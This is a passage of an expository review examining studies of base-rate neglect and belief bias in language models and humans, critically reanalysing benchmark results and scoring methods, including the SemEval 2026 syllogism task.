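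The engineer-lawyer problem has no single right answer, because nobody knows exactly how strongly a sketch suggests an engineer. Kahneman and Tversky therefore compared two groups, and found that people gave almost the same answers whether the pool held 70 engineers or 30. Later replications found a larger effect. Li and Rui averaged them with the original, and for a sketch that resembles an engineer, the average answer was 81% with 70 engineers and 67% with 30. The odds differed by a factor of about 2, while Bayes' rule requires 5.44. This corresponds to a weight w of about 0.4, which means people used the base rate, but less than they should have.

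### Whether the base rate applies

The psychologist Jonathan Koehler argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996) that researchers had exaggerated how often people ignore base rates, and that outside the laboratory the right way to use a base rate is often open to dispute. The 1% in the screening problem is right for women who attend routine screening but too low for a woman who went to her doctor because she had found a lump. The cab problem gives the share of blue cabs in the whole city, but that share may be higher at night or on the street where the accident happened, and one company's drivers may have more accidents. Bayes' rule needs a prior for the particular case, and a statistic about a larger group is only one source of evidence for that prior.

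The usual reply is that an experimenter can stipulate the prior. If someone really drew a sketch at random from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the prior is 70%. Comparing two pools requires even fewer assumptions. The sketch is equally strong evidence for an engineer in both pools, so the likelihood ratio cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's. This answers Koehler's objection for the engineer-lawyer problem, but not Gigerenzer's doubt that subjects believed the draw was random.

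The reply doesn't help with the vaguer problems used in some tests of language models. In 2023 Talboy and Fuller described Steve to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard and had them rank five occupations by probability. All three put librarian first. Talboy and Fuller scored this as an error because, without base rates, Steve is equally likely to have any of the five jobs. But the five occupations differ greatly in size, and shyness and a love of order are probably more common among librarians than among salesmen, so equal probabilities would be right only by coincidence. Putting librarian first may still be a mistake, since there are far more salesmen, but that depends on how much more common the traits are among librarians, which the problem doesn't state.

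### Problems that supply every number

When a problem states the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, a model only has to recognise the type of problem and put the numbers into Bayes' theorem. Early chatbots did this unreliably. Talboy and Fuller gave them the screening problem in natural frequencies.

| Answer to the screening problem (correct: 7.8%) | March 2023 | August 2023 |
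|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 7.7% | 40–50% |
| Bard | 10% | 7.83% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 7.77% |

Each entry is a single reply, so ChatGPT-3.5's decline may be chance. The working in the replies is more informative. GPT-4 counted 8 women out of 103. In March, Bard misread 10 in 1,000 as 10%. In August, it wrote out Bayes' rule but added up the positive results incorrectly. Its figures give 8.4%, but it answered 7.83%, very near the published answer.

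Talboy and Fuller also replaced the numbers with words, so that "very few" women had cancer and "some" of the others tested positive, and asked for a numerical guess. In March ChatGPT-3.5 answered "approximately 7.7%". This figure can't be calculated from those words, so it must have come from the training text, or from the previous question if both were in one conversation. Talboy and Fuller's answer key lists 7.7% as correct for this version too, although without numbers there is no correct answer.

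In August 2024 Li and Rui tested 15 instruction-tuned models on disguised items. One item was the cab problem with the same numbers, rewritten as a night-time attack in which the witness judged the attacker's height.

| Disguised cab problem, August 2024 | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% |

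The larger models could evidently apply the rule to a new story, but GPT-3.5 could not, although its predecessor GPT-3 had come close to the right answer on the original cab problem.

Four of these five large models did badly on one variant, in which a second, less reliable witness contradicts the first. GPT-4o was right 33% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 20%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82%. The scoring may be at fault. The second witness is right 70% of the time, so if the two err independently, the odds that the attacker was tall are (0.15 × 0.8 × 0.3) to (0.85 × 0.2 × 0.7), a probability of 23%. Li and Rui accepted only answers between 40% and 43%, the range for the first witness alone, so a model that used all the evidence correctly would have failed.

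Small models can still make the textbook error of ignoring base rates. *DIAG* (2026), which describes a method for training models on mathematics, gives an example. Machine A makes 60% of a factory's items and machine B makes 40%, and their defect rates are 5% and 3%. A model in training was asked for the probability that a defective item came from A. It compared only the defect rates and answered 5/8 instead of 5/7. It then checked its answer by noting that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, a check that any split between the two machines would pass.

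The mistake is hard to see with these numbers because 5/8 and 5/7 are close. The follow-up problem in *DIAG* therefore has machine A make only 1% of the items. A model that ignores the base rate will still answer 62.5%, but the correct answer is now 1.66%. Tests that use only moderate base rates may therefore miss neglect that extreme base rates would reveal.

#### Chains of thought and natural frequencies

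In a March 2025 study, Araya examined the reasoning as well as the answers, using a children's puzzle about a hidden card. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it is not. The cat says that the card is not next to it. Out of 100 cases, the cat would say this in 18 of the 90 where the card is next to it and in 9 of the 10 where it is not. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of those 27 cases, so the cat is probably lying.

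In February 2025 Araya gave the puzzle to two reasoning-tuned models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and to Gemini Flash 2.0. After 32 seconds of reasoning, o3-mini concluded that the cat was unlikely to lie and gave the wrong answer, a clear case of base-rate neglect. R1's reasoning wavered for a long time before it applied Bayes' theorem and reached the correct answer. Gemini answered correctly once, by using the base rate alone, and incorrectly once, by taking the cat's statement as true.

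None of the three models used natural frequencies unprompted. When Araya told them to, all three gave the right answer, but only o3-mini reasoned correctly, by counting 180 cases out of 270. R1 kept going back to percentages and arrived at 50%. Araya calls this avoidance of natural frequencies a "phobia" and blames training text written by experts, who prefer formulas. But preferring formulas need not be a weakness in a model that can calculate. The evidence is also limited to one puzzle, tried once or twice per model. The models had to work out from a list of pixel coordinates which object was nearest the cat, and this geometry may have caused some of the confusion.

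#### Current models

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran a much larger test on models from autumn 2026. Jhang wrote 24 new scenarios, used 20 of them in the main test, and set the base rate at 1%, 10% or 30%. Half the questions used probabilities and half used natural frequencies. For each model, Jhang estimated a slope that corresponds to the weight w above.

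In October and November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3-8B (with its thinking phase off), all had slopes near 1 and small errors. The models did so well in the trial run that Jhang dropped the planned hypothesis tests on base rates. The scenarios were new, so the models can't have recalled the answers, though they may well have recalled the method. Base-rate neglect has largely disappeared on problems of this kind, so presenting them in natural frequencies can improve the answers only slightly.

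Jhang's questions gave the numbers in tables, and small models without a thinking phase did worse when a follow-up put the numbers into a story. GPT-4o-mini missed the correct probability by an average of 10.9 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 29.9. These averages come from only four problems, and the follow-up also changed the software and the answer format, so the story format may not explain the whole drop. GPT-4o-mini's error fell to 6.4 points when it was told to work through the update explicitly.

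### A stereotype against a stated base rate

Stereotype problems state the base rate but leave the reader to judge how strong the evidence is. Without a number for that strength to put into Bayes' rule, the reader can easily judge by resemblance instead (representativeness), as in the Linda problem. Li and Rui tested this in July 2024 with a new version of the engineer-lawyer problem. In the problem, psychologists have written descriptions of 100 professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the other way round. A model reads a randomly chosen description of a man called Jason and gives the probability that he is a computer scientist.

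One description is neutral, one fits the stereotype of a computer scientist (Jason enjoys coding and mathematical puzzles), and one fits the humanities. The first figure in each cell of the table is for the pool with many computer scientists, and the second is for the pool with few. The figures for people come from the original problem, which used pools of 70% and 30% engineers.

| July 2024 | Neutral | Computer-science stereotype | Humanities stereotype |
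|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75%, 25% | 78%, 74% | 24%, 24% |
| GPT-4 | 75%, 25% | 82%, 79% | 21%, 20% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75%, 25% | 76%, 65% | 21%, 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71%, 27% | 89%, 76% | 24%, 20% |
| Mistral Large | 75%, 50% | 84%, 77% | 30%, 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75%, 25% | 88%, 83% | 20%, 13% |
| People | 63%, 43% | 81%, 67% | 32%, 19% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds for the two pools should differ by a factor of 9 whatever the description. With the neutral description, the factor was at or very near 9 for four of the six models. With the stereotypes, it was close to 1 for most models. For the computer-science sketch, the weight w is 0.08 for GPT-4, 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the models thus neglected the base rate more than people do. Koehler's objection has little force here, because the prompt states that the draw is random and the comparison doesn't depend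 on an agreed view of Jason.

Li and Rui conclude that the models have two ways of judging, one that follows Bayes' rule and one that follows resemblance. The neutral description is weak evidence for the first, because GPT-4o answered exactly 75% and 25%, which it could have done by repeating the number in the prompt. The real test is combining a base rate with informative evidence, and GPT-4o failed it. If its answer of 74% for the second pool was right, its answer for the first should have been about 96%, but it was 78%.

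GPT-4o could nevertheless do the calculation. When Li and Rui changed one word of the prompt, from "indicate" your probability to "compute" it, the answers for the computer-science stereotype became 95% and 67%, and the factor rose to about 10. Replacing "probability" with "posterior" had a similar effect. Both changes make the prompt look like a statistics exercise without altering the problem, and GPT-4o then worked through Bayes' rule step by step.

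Li and Rui suggest that the cause lies in training. Developers teach a model human preferences by showing a reward model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In their account, these pairs reward attention to distinguishing features and contain no information about how common anything is, while worked exercises teach the model to use the formula when a question looks like an exercise. The explanation about exercises fits the effect of "compute". The explanation about preferences is a conjecture that they did not test. Testing it would have required comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the study included only instruction-tuned models.

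This evidence is over two years old and includes no reasoning-tuned model. Such a model might well start calculating without the word "compute", but Jhang's base-rate questions can't show whether it would, because they include no stereotype. Two other results that researchers classify as base-rate neglect don't show this either. The question with that label in the study by Bini and colleagues is actually the Linda problem. Huang and colleagues cite *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* as showing that GPT-4 neglects base rates about as often as people do, but most of the wrong answers in that study were not the typical human mistake.

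### Base rates that a model has to recall

Outside experiments, questions seldom include base rates. Someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot doesn't say how common each disease is, so the model has to supply those rates from memory and then use them.

Li and Rui's hardest test, from August 2024, describes Adam, an American graduate student who is curious about plants, loves animals and enjoys puzzles. GPT-4o put the chance that Adam studied agricultural and veterinary science at 44%. Asked separately, it estimated that 2% of graduate students were in that field. Both figures can be right only if the description fits students in that field about 39 times as often as it fits other students.

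GPT-4o estimated that the description would fit 81% of the first group and 75% of the second, which still puts Adam's chance at about 2%. Li and Rui infer that the description is almost worthless as evidence and that the models judged by resemblance alone. This probably overstates the error. A deep love of animals is surely more common among future vets, and the description is unlikely to fit three quarters of all other graduate students, so GPT-4o may have misunderstood the question about fit. Even so, a factor of 39 looks too high.

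Telling GPT-4o to apply Bayes' rule did not solve the problem. Li and Rui wrote four increasingly explicit prompts, and only the last one led to a step-by-step calculation. Even then, GPT-4o used priors of 10% to 30% for a field whose base rate it had estimated at 2% to 4% when asked separately. In the Jason problem, a single word had been enough because the prompt included the base rate.

A recalled base rate can also be wrong. Bard supported its ranking of Steve's possible jobs with the false claim that there are many more jobs for librarians than for salesmen. One source of such mistakes is that text does not record things in proportion to how often they happen. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) gives the example of programming forums, where people who don't know an answer stay silent, so training data from the forums contains few cases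 of "I don't know". Scholten and colleagues call this base-rate neglect too, but that stretches the term, because a model could give full weight to its base rate and still go wrong if the base rate came from a biased sample.

#### Rare diseases

*MoBayes* (2026) compares two approaches to medical diagnosis: a program that calculates with Bayes' rule and a language model that diagnoses on its own. The test covered 49 diseases, divided into common, medium and rare. The program was about equally accurate on all three groups, but the language model did much worse on the rare diseases. *MoBayes* attributes this to the model's training text, in which common diseases appear more often.

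If that is right, the model leaned towards common diseases, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect. This may not have been a mistake. When two diseases explain the symptoms equally well, the common one is more likely, and a doctor who always chooses it will miss most of the rare cases. Correct use of base rates would therefore lead to lower accuracy on rare diseases. To find out whether the model gave base rates too much weight, one would have to compare its probabilities with the true ones.

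*Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that ranks diagnoses by how often each one appears together with the patient's symptoms in two large collections of web text. The program can match a language model on diagnosis questions, so a good score does not show that a model has combined a disease's prevalence with the evidence.

There is little evidence on how much weight models give to base rates they recall. Neither medical study measures this, and the closest test, the one about Adam, used models from 2024.

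### The doctor and the nurse

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) also makes models supply their own base rates. The study uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repeat experiments that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji ran on people in 2019. Both models were old when the study appeared in September 2026.

Vitali and Banaji told language models that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that the man (or, in other runs, the woman) had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji put the model's first answer and these percentages into Bayes' rule and compared the result with its second answer. The two were close across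 420 runs per model, and they conclude that the models reason in a nearly Bayesian way, much as people do.

The task can't support that conclusion, because in at least 99% of the runs the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. Suppose a model gives the man a 67% chance of being the doctor and thinks that 20% of doctors perform surgery. After the man has performed surgery, his chance is

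0.67 × 0.2 / (0.67 × 0.2 + 0.33 × 0) = 1.

If a model puts the chance that a nurse performs surgery at zero, the answer is 1 whether the prior is 0.67 or 0.01. A model that ignored base rates would therefore get the same score as one that used them perfectly. People usually allowed that a few nurses perform surgery, so the prior still mattered for them. Vitali and Banaji note that the zeros push the posterior to 100%, but they treat this as a sign of rigid, rule-like thinking and not as a flaw in the test.

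The first estimates are more informative about recalled base rates. The median chance that the man was the doctor was 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o, and both figures look too low. If 60% of doctors and 10% of nurses are men, the odds that the man is the doctor and the woman the nurse are 0.6 × 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.1, a probability of about 93%. The models may have used only the share of men among doctors and left out the fact that most nurses are women.

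The order of the questions had a large effect. When the question about how many doctors and nurses perform surgery came first, Claude gave a posterior of 100% in all 210 runs. When it came last, the median was 95%, which contradicts the 0% that Claude then gave for nurses. GPT-4o showed a similar effect, and people a smaller one. This is probably because a model that has just written that no nurse performs surgery can use that statement in its next answer.

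#### The condemnation of Person X

In the second half of the study, the models judged someone else's reasoning. After a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant, and some unrelated questions, the prompt described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and "Person X", who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice.

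People's median ratings were 3 to 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 on every scale and Claude's were 1. Claude gave the lowest possible rating for both fairness and justice in all 840 runs. In a separate experiment with imaginary money, Claude gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who called the two equally likely to be doctors, while GPT-4o gave both recipients almost the same amount. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models condemned another person for using base rates just after using them themselves.

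But the models' zeros undermine this charge as well. If no nurse ever performs surgery, a man and a woman who have each performed it are certain to be doctors, leaving aside other jobs. "Equally likely" is then the right answer, and Person X is wrong. In the earlier experiment, the models gave whichever person had operated, man or woman, a nearly 100% chance of being a doctor, so their low accuracy ratings are consistent with their own calculations. People who think some nurses perform surgery can't use this defense.

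The same defence works less well for other jobs. Vitali and Banaji also had the models judge claims that a man who carves a pig, puts out a fire or pours concrete is more likely than a woman doing the same to be a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, respectively. People condemned these claims less than the one about doctors, and their condemnation of the one about construction workers was not statistically significant. Both models strongly condemned all three. Plenty of people pour concrete without being construction workers, so the share of men in the trade should affect the answer. The models seem to have applied a general rule against claims about gender, whether or not the base rate was relevant.

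## Belief bias: judging a syllogism by its conclusion

The conjunction rule and Bayes' rule concern how probable a statement is, while deductive logic concerns whether a statement must be true if certain others are. Knowing a lot about the world can make deductions harder to judge, because a conclusion may be true without following from the premises.

### Statement forms and validity

Each of the three statements in a syllogism has one of four forms: "all S are P", "no S are P", "some S are P" or "some S are not P". S and P stand for classes, such as robins and birds, and "some" means at least one.

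| Form | Traditional letter | True when |
|---|---|---|
| All S are P | A | every member of S is in P |
| No S are P | E | S and P have no member in common |
| Some S are P | I | at least one member of S is in P |
| Some S are not P | O | at least one member of S is outside P |

The two premises of a syllogism share a term that does not appear in the conclusion. Each of the three statements can take four forms, and the terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 kinds of syllogism. Only 24 are valid, even on the traditional assumption that every class has members.

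An argument is valid if its premises guarantee its conclusion. Validity depends only on form, so replacing the argument's terms with others doesn't change it. Believability depends on content, so a valid or invalid argument can have a believable or unbelievable conclusion, which gives four combinations. The examples come from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*.

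| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form. Insects and mice both need oxygen, but mice are not insects, so the argument about roses is invalid too. The argument about whales is valid despite its false first premise, because whales would walk if all mammals did.

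### The human result and how to measure it

Evans, Barston and Pollard ran the classic experiment, described in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). They asked people to judge whether syllogisms were valid. People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, according to *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022). They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. One possible reason is that people check the logic mainly when they dislike the conclusion.

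The usual measure of belief bias is the content effect:

content effect = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict.

Logic and belief agree on valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. Suppose someone accepts 90% of the valid believable arguments, 60% of the valid unbelievable ones, 70% of the invalid believable ones and 20% of the invalid unbelievable ones. That person judges 90% and 80% of the arguments correctly where logic and belief agree, and 60% and 30% where they conflict. The content effect is the difference between the averages, 85% and 45%, or 40 points.

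A believable conclusion raises acceptance by 30 points for valid arguments and 50 for invalid ones, and the content effect is also the average of these two increases. A general preference for one answer cancels out. Someone who calls every argument valid is right half the time whether or not believability matches validity, so their content effect is zero. But the preference cancels out only if a test contains all four combinations of validity and believability in equal numbers, and several of the largest tests of language models don't.

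### The first tests of language models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new syllogisms, which could not have been in the models' training data, and tested both models and people on them. Their paper illustrates the bias with two invalid arguments that both begin "All students read". One continues "some people who read also write essays; therefore some students write essays", and the other "some people who read are professors; therefore some students are professors". People are much more likely to accept the first.

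The work first appeared in 2022, and the 2024 journal version covers Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Like people, all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and each difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.01). People, the larger PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 also showed the asymmetry found in the 1983 study: they tended to accept believable conclusions whatever the logic, and their answers depended more on the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 did not show this asymmetry. Even among arguments of the same type, those that people found hard tended to be hard for the models.

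Chinchilla and PaLM 2 are base models, and Flan-PaLM 2 is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2. Belief bias can therefore arise from learning to predict text, and the instruction tuning of that period did not remove it. When nonsense words replaced real ones, people and models slightly favoured the answer "valid", so part of their tendency to accept arguments did not depend on belief.

Eisape and colleagues tested the PaLM 2 family in *A systematic comparison of syllogistic reasoning in humans and language models* (2024). Even the largest models were sensitive to the order of the terms, according to Akinfaderin and Diallo's *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). This effect comes from an argument's structure, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of belief bias.

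### Five thousand questions with the same answer

Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores in *BIS Reasoning 1.0*. They wrote 5,000 Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions and asked models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each conclusion followed logically from the premises. They also used more than 300 items from an older set, NeuBAROCO, in which logic and belief conflict.

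| Model, tested in 2025 | BIS Reasoning | NeuBAROCO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning effort | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.3% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 61.1% |

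All 5,000 syllogisms are valid, so a program that always answered "yes" would outscore every model in the table. Claude 3 Opus, an instruction-tuned model from February 2024, evidently failed to say "yes" on more than nine in ten of them. Belief bias would explain that, but so would a general reluctance to say that anything follows logically. Separating the two explanations would require testing whether Opus accepts valid arguments with believable conclusions.

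Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models with very low scores favour believable conclusions even when they are invalid. Their set can't show this, since it contains no believable conclusions and no invalid arguments. Another reason for caution is that their set and NeuBAROCO can't both be measuring belief bias alone, since Opus did far better on NeuBAROCO, where GPT-4o also did better than GPT-5-mini.

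The high scores are easier to trust for at least one model, gpt-oss-20b. It also answered 99.5% of the questions correctly on the test by Poddar and colleagues, which mixes valid and invalid arguments, so it can't have been giving the same answer every time.

Nguyen and colleagues then retested GPT-4o on 100 items it had got wrong. With the original prompt it got only 5 right, so the improvements with other prompts are unlikely to be chance. It got 87 right when asked to reason step by step and 76 when warned that logic and belief might conflict. But it also got 65 right when merely asked politely, which gave it no information about logic. The correct answer was always "yes", so any wording that made GPT-4o more likely to say "yes" would have appeared to reduce belief bias.

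The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b-instruct3 scored 11.1%, partly because its reasoning often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. A later model in the family scored 84.7%.

### When nonsense counts as unbelievable

In a December 2025 preprint, Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on valid and invalid arguments in English. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each: one with the premises in reverse order, one with nonsense words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and one with both changes. Of the resulting 160 items, 76 are valid.

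Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. It was under 2 points for the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6) and reached 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Poddar and colleagues conclude that most models have belief bias and that better reasoners have less of it.

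The nonsense items are a problem because the study labels all 80 of their conclusions unbelievable, although nobody has beliefs about blargs. The study therefore counts a valid nonsense argument as a conflict between logic and belief, and an invalid one as agreement. Poddar and colleagues' totals imply the following numbers of items.

| | Believable | Unbelievable | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 (agreement) | 20 (conflict) | 38 (scored as conflict) |
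| Invalid | 20 (conflict) | 22 (agreement) | 42 (scored as agreement) |

Nearly half of the 78 "conflict" items contain no conflict. Worse, most of the "conflict" items are valid and most of the "agreement" items are invalid, so a preference for one answer no longer cancels out when accuracy on the two sets is compared. A model that called every argument invalid would get 64 of the 82 agreement items right (78%) and 20 of the 78 conflict items (26%). This 52-point gap would be larger than that of any model in the study, even though the answers did not depend on the content.

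Some of the models leaned heavily towards one answer. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. The last column below gives the gap that a model would have if it accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual rates, regardless of their content.

| Model | Valid arguments accepted | Reported gap | Gap from the rates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | +46.9 | +43 |
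| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 43% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | +0.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | −13.7 | −25 |

The model with the largest gap may thus have little belief bias, and Qwen3-Next Thinking may have none. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite probably has some, because its preference for one answer explains only 2 points of its 12.5-point gap. Gemma 3 27B probably does too, although the study lists it as biased in the opposite direction. Gemma accepted more than half of the invalid arguments, which would have made its gap even more negative if belief had played no part.

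Across all 14 models, the rates alone produce an average gap of about 7 points, which leaves about 4 points for belief. This average understates the effect on ordinary arguments because half of the items are nonsense and can't show belief bias. On the meaningful half, the effect could be about 8 points. These estimates assume that a model accepts arguments about blargs as readily as arguments about whales, which may not be true of every model.

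Poddar and colleagues also scored each model's validity answers against whether the conclusion was believable. Average accuracy was 56%, which they report as poor performance at judging plausibility, although they never asked the models to judge it. Validity and believability match on 82 of the 160 items, so a model with perfect logic would score 51% on this measure, and the best models scored about 52%.

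The wording of the prompt may have added some confusion. Models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "incorrect" if it did not, but people would also ordinarily call the statement that whales walk "incorrect". As with "probable" in the Linda problem, the everyday meaning of the word favours the answer that is scored as biased.

### A competition to remove the content effect

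In January 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of language technology competitions, held one on syllogisms (Task 11). Entrants had to build systems that judge validity regardless of plausibility. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, split about equally among the four combinations of validity and plausibility. One invalid syllogism with a true conclusion reads, in simpler words, "Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. Therefore every canine is a mammal."

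The first of the four subtasks was to judge English syllogisms. The second added irrelevant premises, which the system had to tell apart from the relevant ones. The third and fourth repeated the first two in twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, although the training data were only in English.

#### The score

The ranking used a combined score:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

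With an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 3, the score is 95 / (1 + ln 4) = 95 / 2.386 = 39.8. With no content effect, it would be 95. The subtasks with distractors replace accuracy with the average of accuracy and a measure of premise selection.

"Content effect" has an unusual meaning here. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the definition. It is the average of four differences in accuracy, all taken as positive numbers:

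- valid plausible against valid implausible arguments
- invalid plausible against invalid implausible arguments
- valid plausible against invalid plausible arguments
- valid implausible against invalid implausible arguments.

The first two differences show whether plausibility matters. The last two show whether a system does better on valid or on invalid arguments, and it can do so even if content has no influence. A system that calls everything invalid scores 0% on both valid groups and 100% on both invalid ones. Its four differences are therefore 0, 0, 100 and 100, and its content effect is their average, 50. The measure confuses a difference between valid and invalid arguments with an effect of content, which is the same confusion as in the study with the nonsense words.

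Akinfaderin and Diallo used five combinations of model and prompt, drawn from Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B, to vote on each of the 960 training syllogisms.

| Accuracy of the five-way vote | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Invalid | 90.2% | 91.9% |

Believability changed accuracy by 0.1 points on valid arguments and 1.7 on invalid ones. Accuracy differed between valid and invalid arguments by 5.7 and 4.1 points. Most of the reported content effect of 3.39 therefore comes from a slight bias toward answering "valid".

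Chance inflates the measure as well. Because all differences count as positive, random errors can't cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues show that a system with no bias and accuracy a (from 0 to 1) will on average have a measured content effect of about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)),

where N is the number of items in each of the four groups. The English test had 191 items, so N is about 48, and an unbiased system that is right 98% of the time should expect a content effect of 2.3. That more than halves its score. In their simulations, only four of the submissions to the first subtask had a content effect significantly above what an unbiased system would have.

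Near the top of the ranking, the results are almost arbitrary. One team got a single item wrong, for an accuracy of 99.48%, and scored 57.68. Another got four wrong but scored 95.81, because its errors were spread so evenly over the groups that its content effect was 0.02.

#### Why some systems scored 100

At least nine of the 35 teams in the first subtask scored 100. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them used Google's Gemini 3 Flash only to rewrite each argument, for example changing "There are no bikes that can be called cars" to "No A are B". An ordinary program then identified the forms of the three statements and the arrangement of the terms, and looked up the combination in a list of the 24 valid ones. The system in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also scored 100 by looking up the 24 valid forms.

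The lookup can't make a logical mistake, and letters such as A and B have no content to believe or disbelieve, so a correct translation gives a correct answer. But the language model never judges whether an argument is valid, so a perfect score shows only that it can recognise "all", "no", "some" and "some are not" in varied wording.

Kartáč and colleagues compared how well one small reasoning-tuned model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, translated and judged arguments, using 500 of the training items. When the model translated each argument into logical notation and a theorem prover checked whether it was valid, accuracy was 95.8%. When the model judged the original arguments itself, accuracy was 84.2%, so the score with the prover overstated the model's own judgment. Accuracy fell to 79.2% when the model judged the translations, which still used words such as "bird" to name classes.

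Translating arguments into symbolic form can be difficult. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, the symbolic checker alone correctly judged 97.6% of invalid arguments but only 52.2% of valid ones. A translation mistake usually breaks a valid argument and very seldom repairs an invalid one. The checker's measured content effect was 26.3, although believability made a difference of no more than 3.4 points in either group.

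A system can also reach 100 without a checker. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small text classifiers on artificial syllogisms built from all 256 forms, mixed with the original training set. The classifiers scored 100 on the first three subtasks. On the first, even the version without measures against bias was perfect after training on 23,524 examples. Because training can cover every form, these classifiers may have learned to recognise syllogisms without gaining any wider ability to reason.

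Training a general language model in a similar way was less successful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real names. It reached 96.3% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, which is no larger than expected by chance at that accuracy. The best small model in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), trained on a mixture of ordinary and symbolic language, had a combined score of 27.8.

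#### What the models did on their own

The most useful results on belief bias are the baselines, for which teams used a language model without a checker. Muhamad and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash this way on all four subtasks. The last column applies the formula from Kartáč and colleagues to the accuracy in the second column.

| Gemini 3 Flash, early 2026 | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with checker | Content effect alone | Expected without bias |
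|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4% | 100% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| English with distractors | 95.8% | 98.9% | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Twelve languages | 96.9% | 100% | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Twelve languages with distractors | 87.0% | 90.6% | 7.3 | 5.5 |

In plain English syllogisms, there is no sign of belief bias beyond chance. In the other subtasks, the content effect is one or two points higher than expected, which could be chance in tests of this size. The content effect is also higher outside English, which Muhamad and colleagues take as evidence that content interferes more in other languages, but an unbiased model that made the same number of errors would also have a higher content effect.

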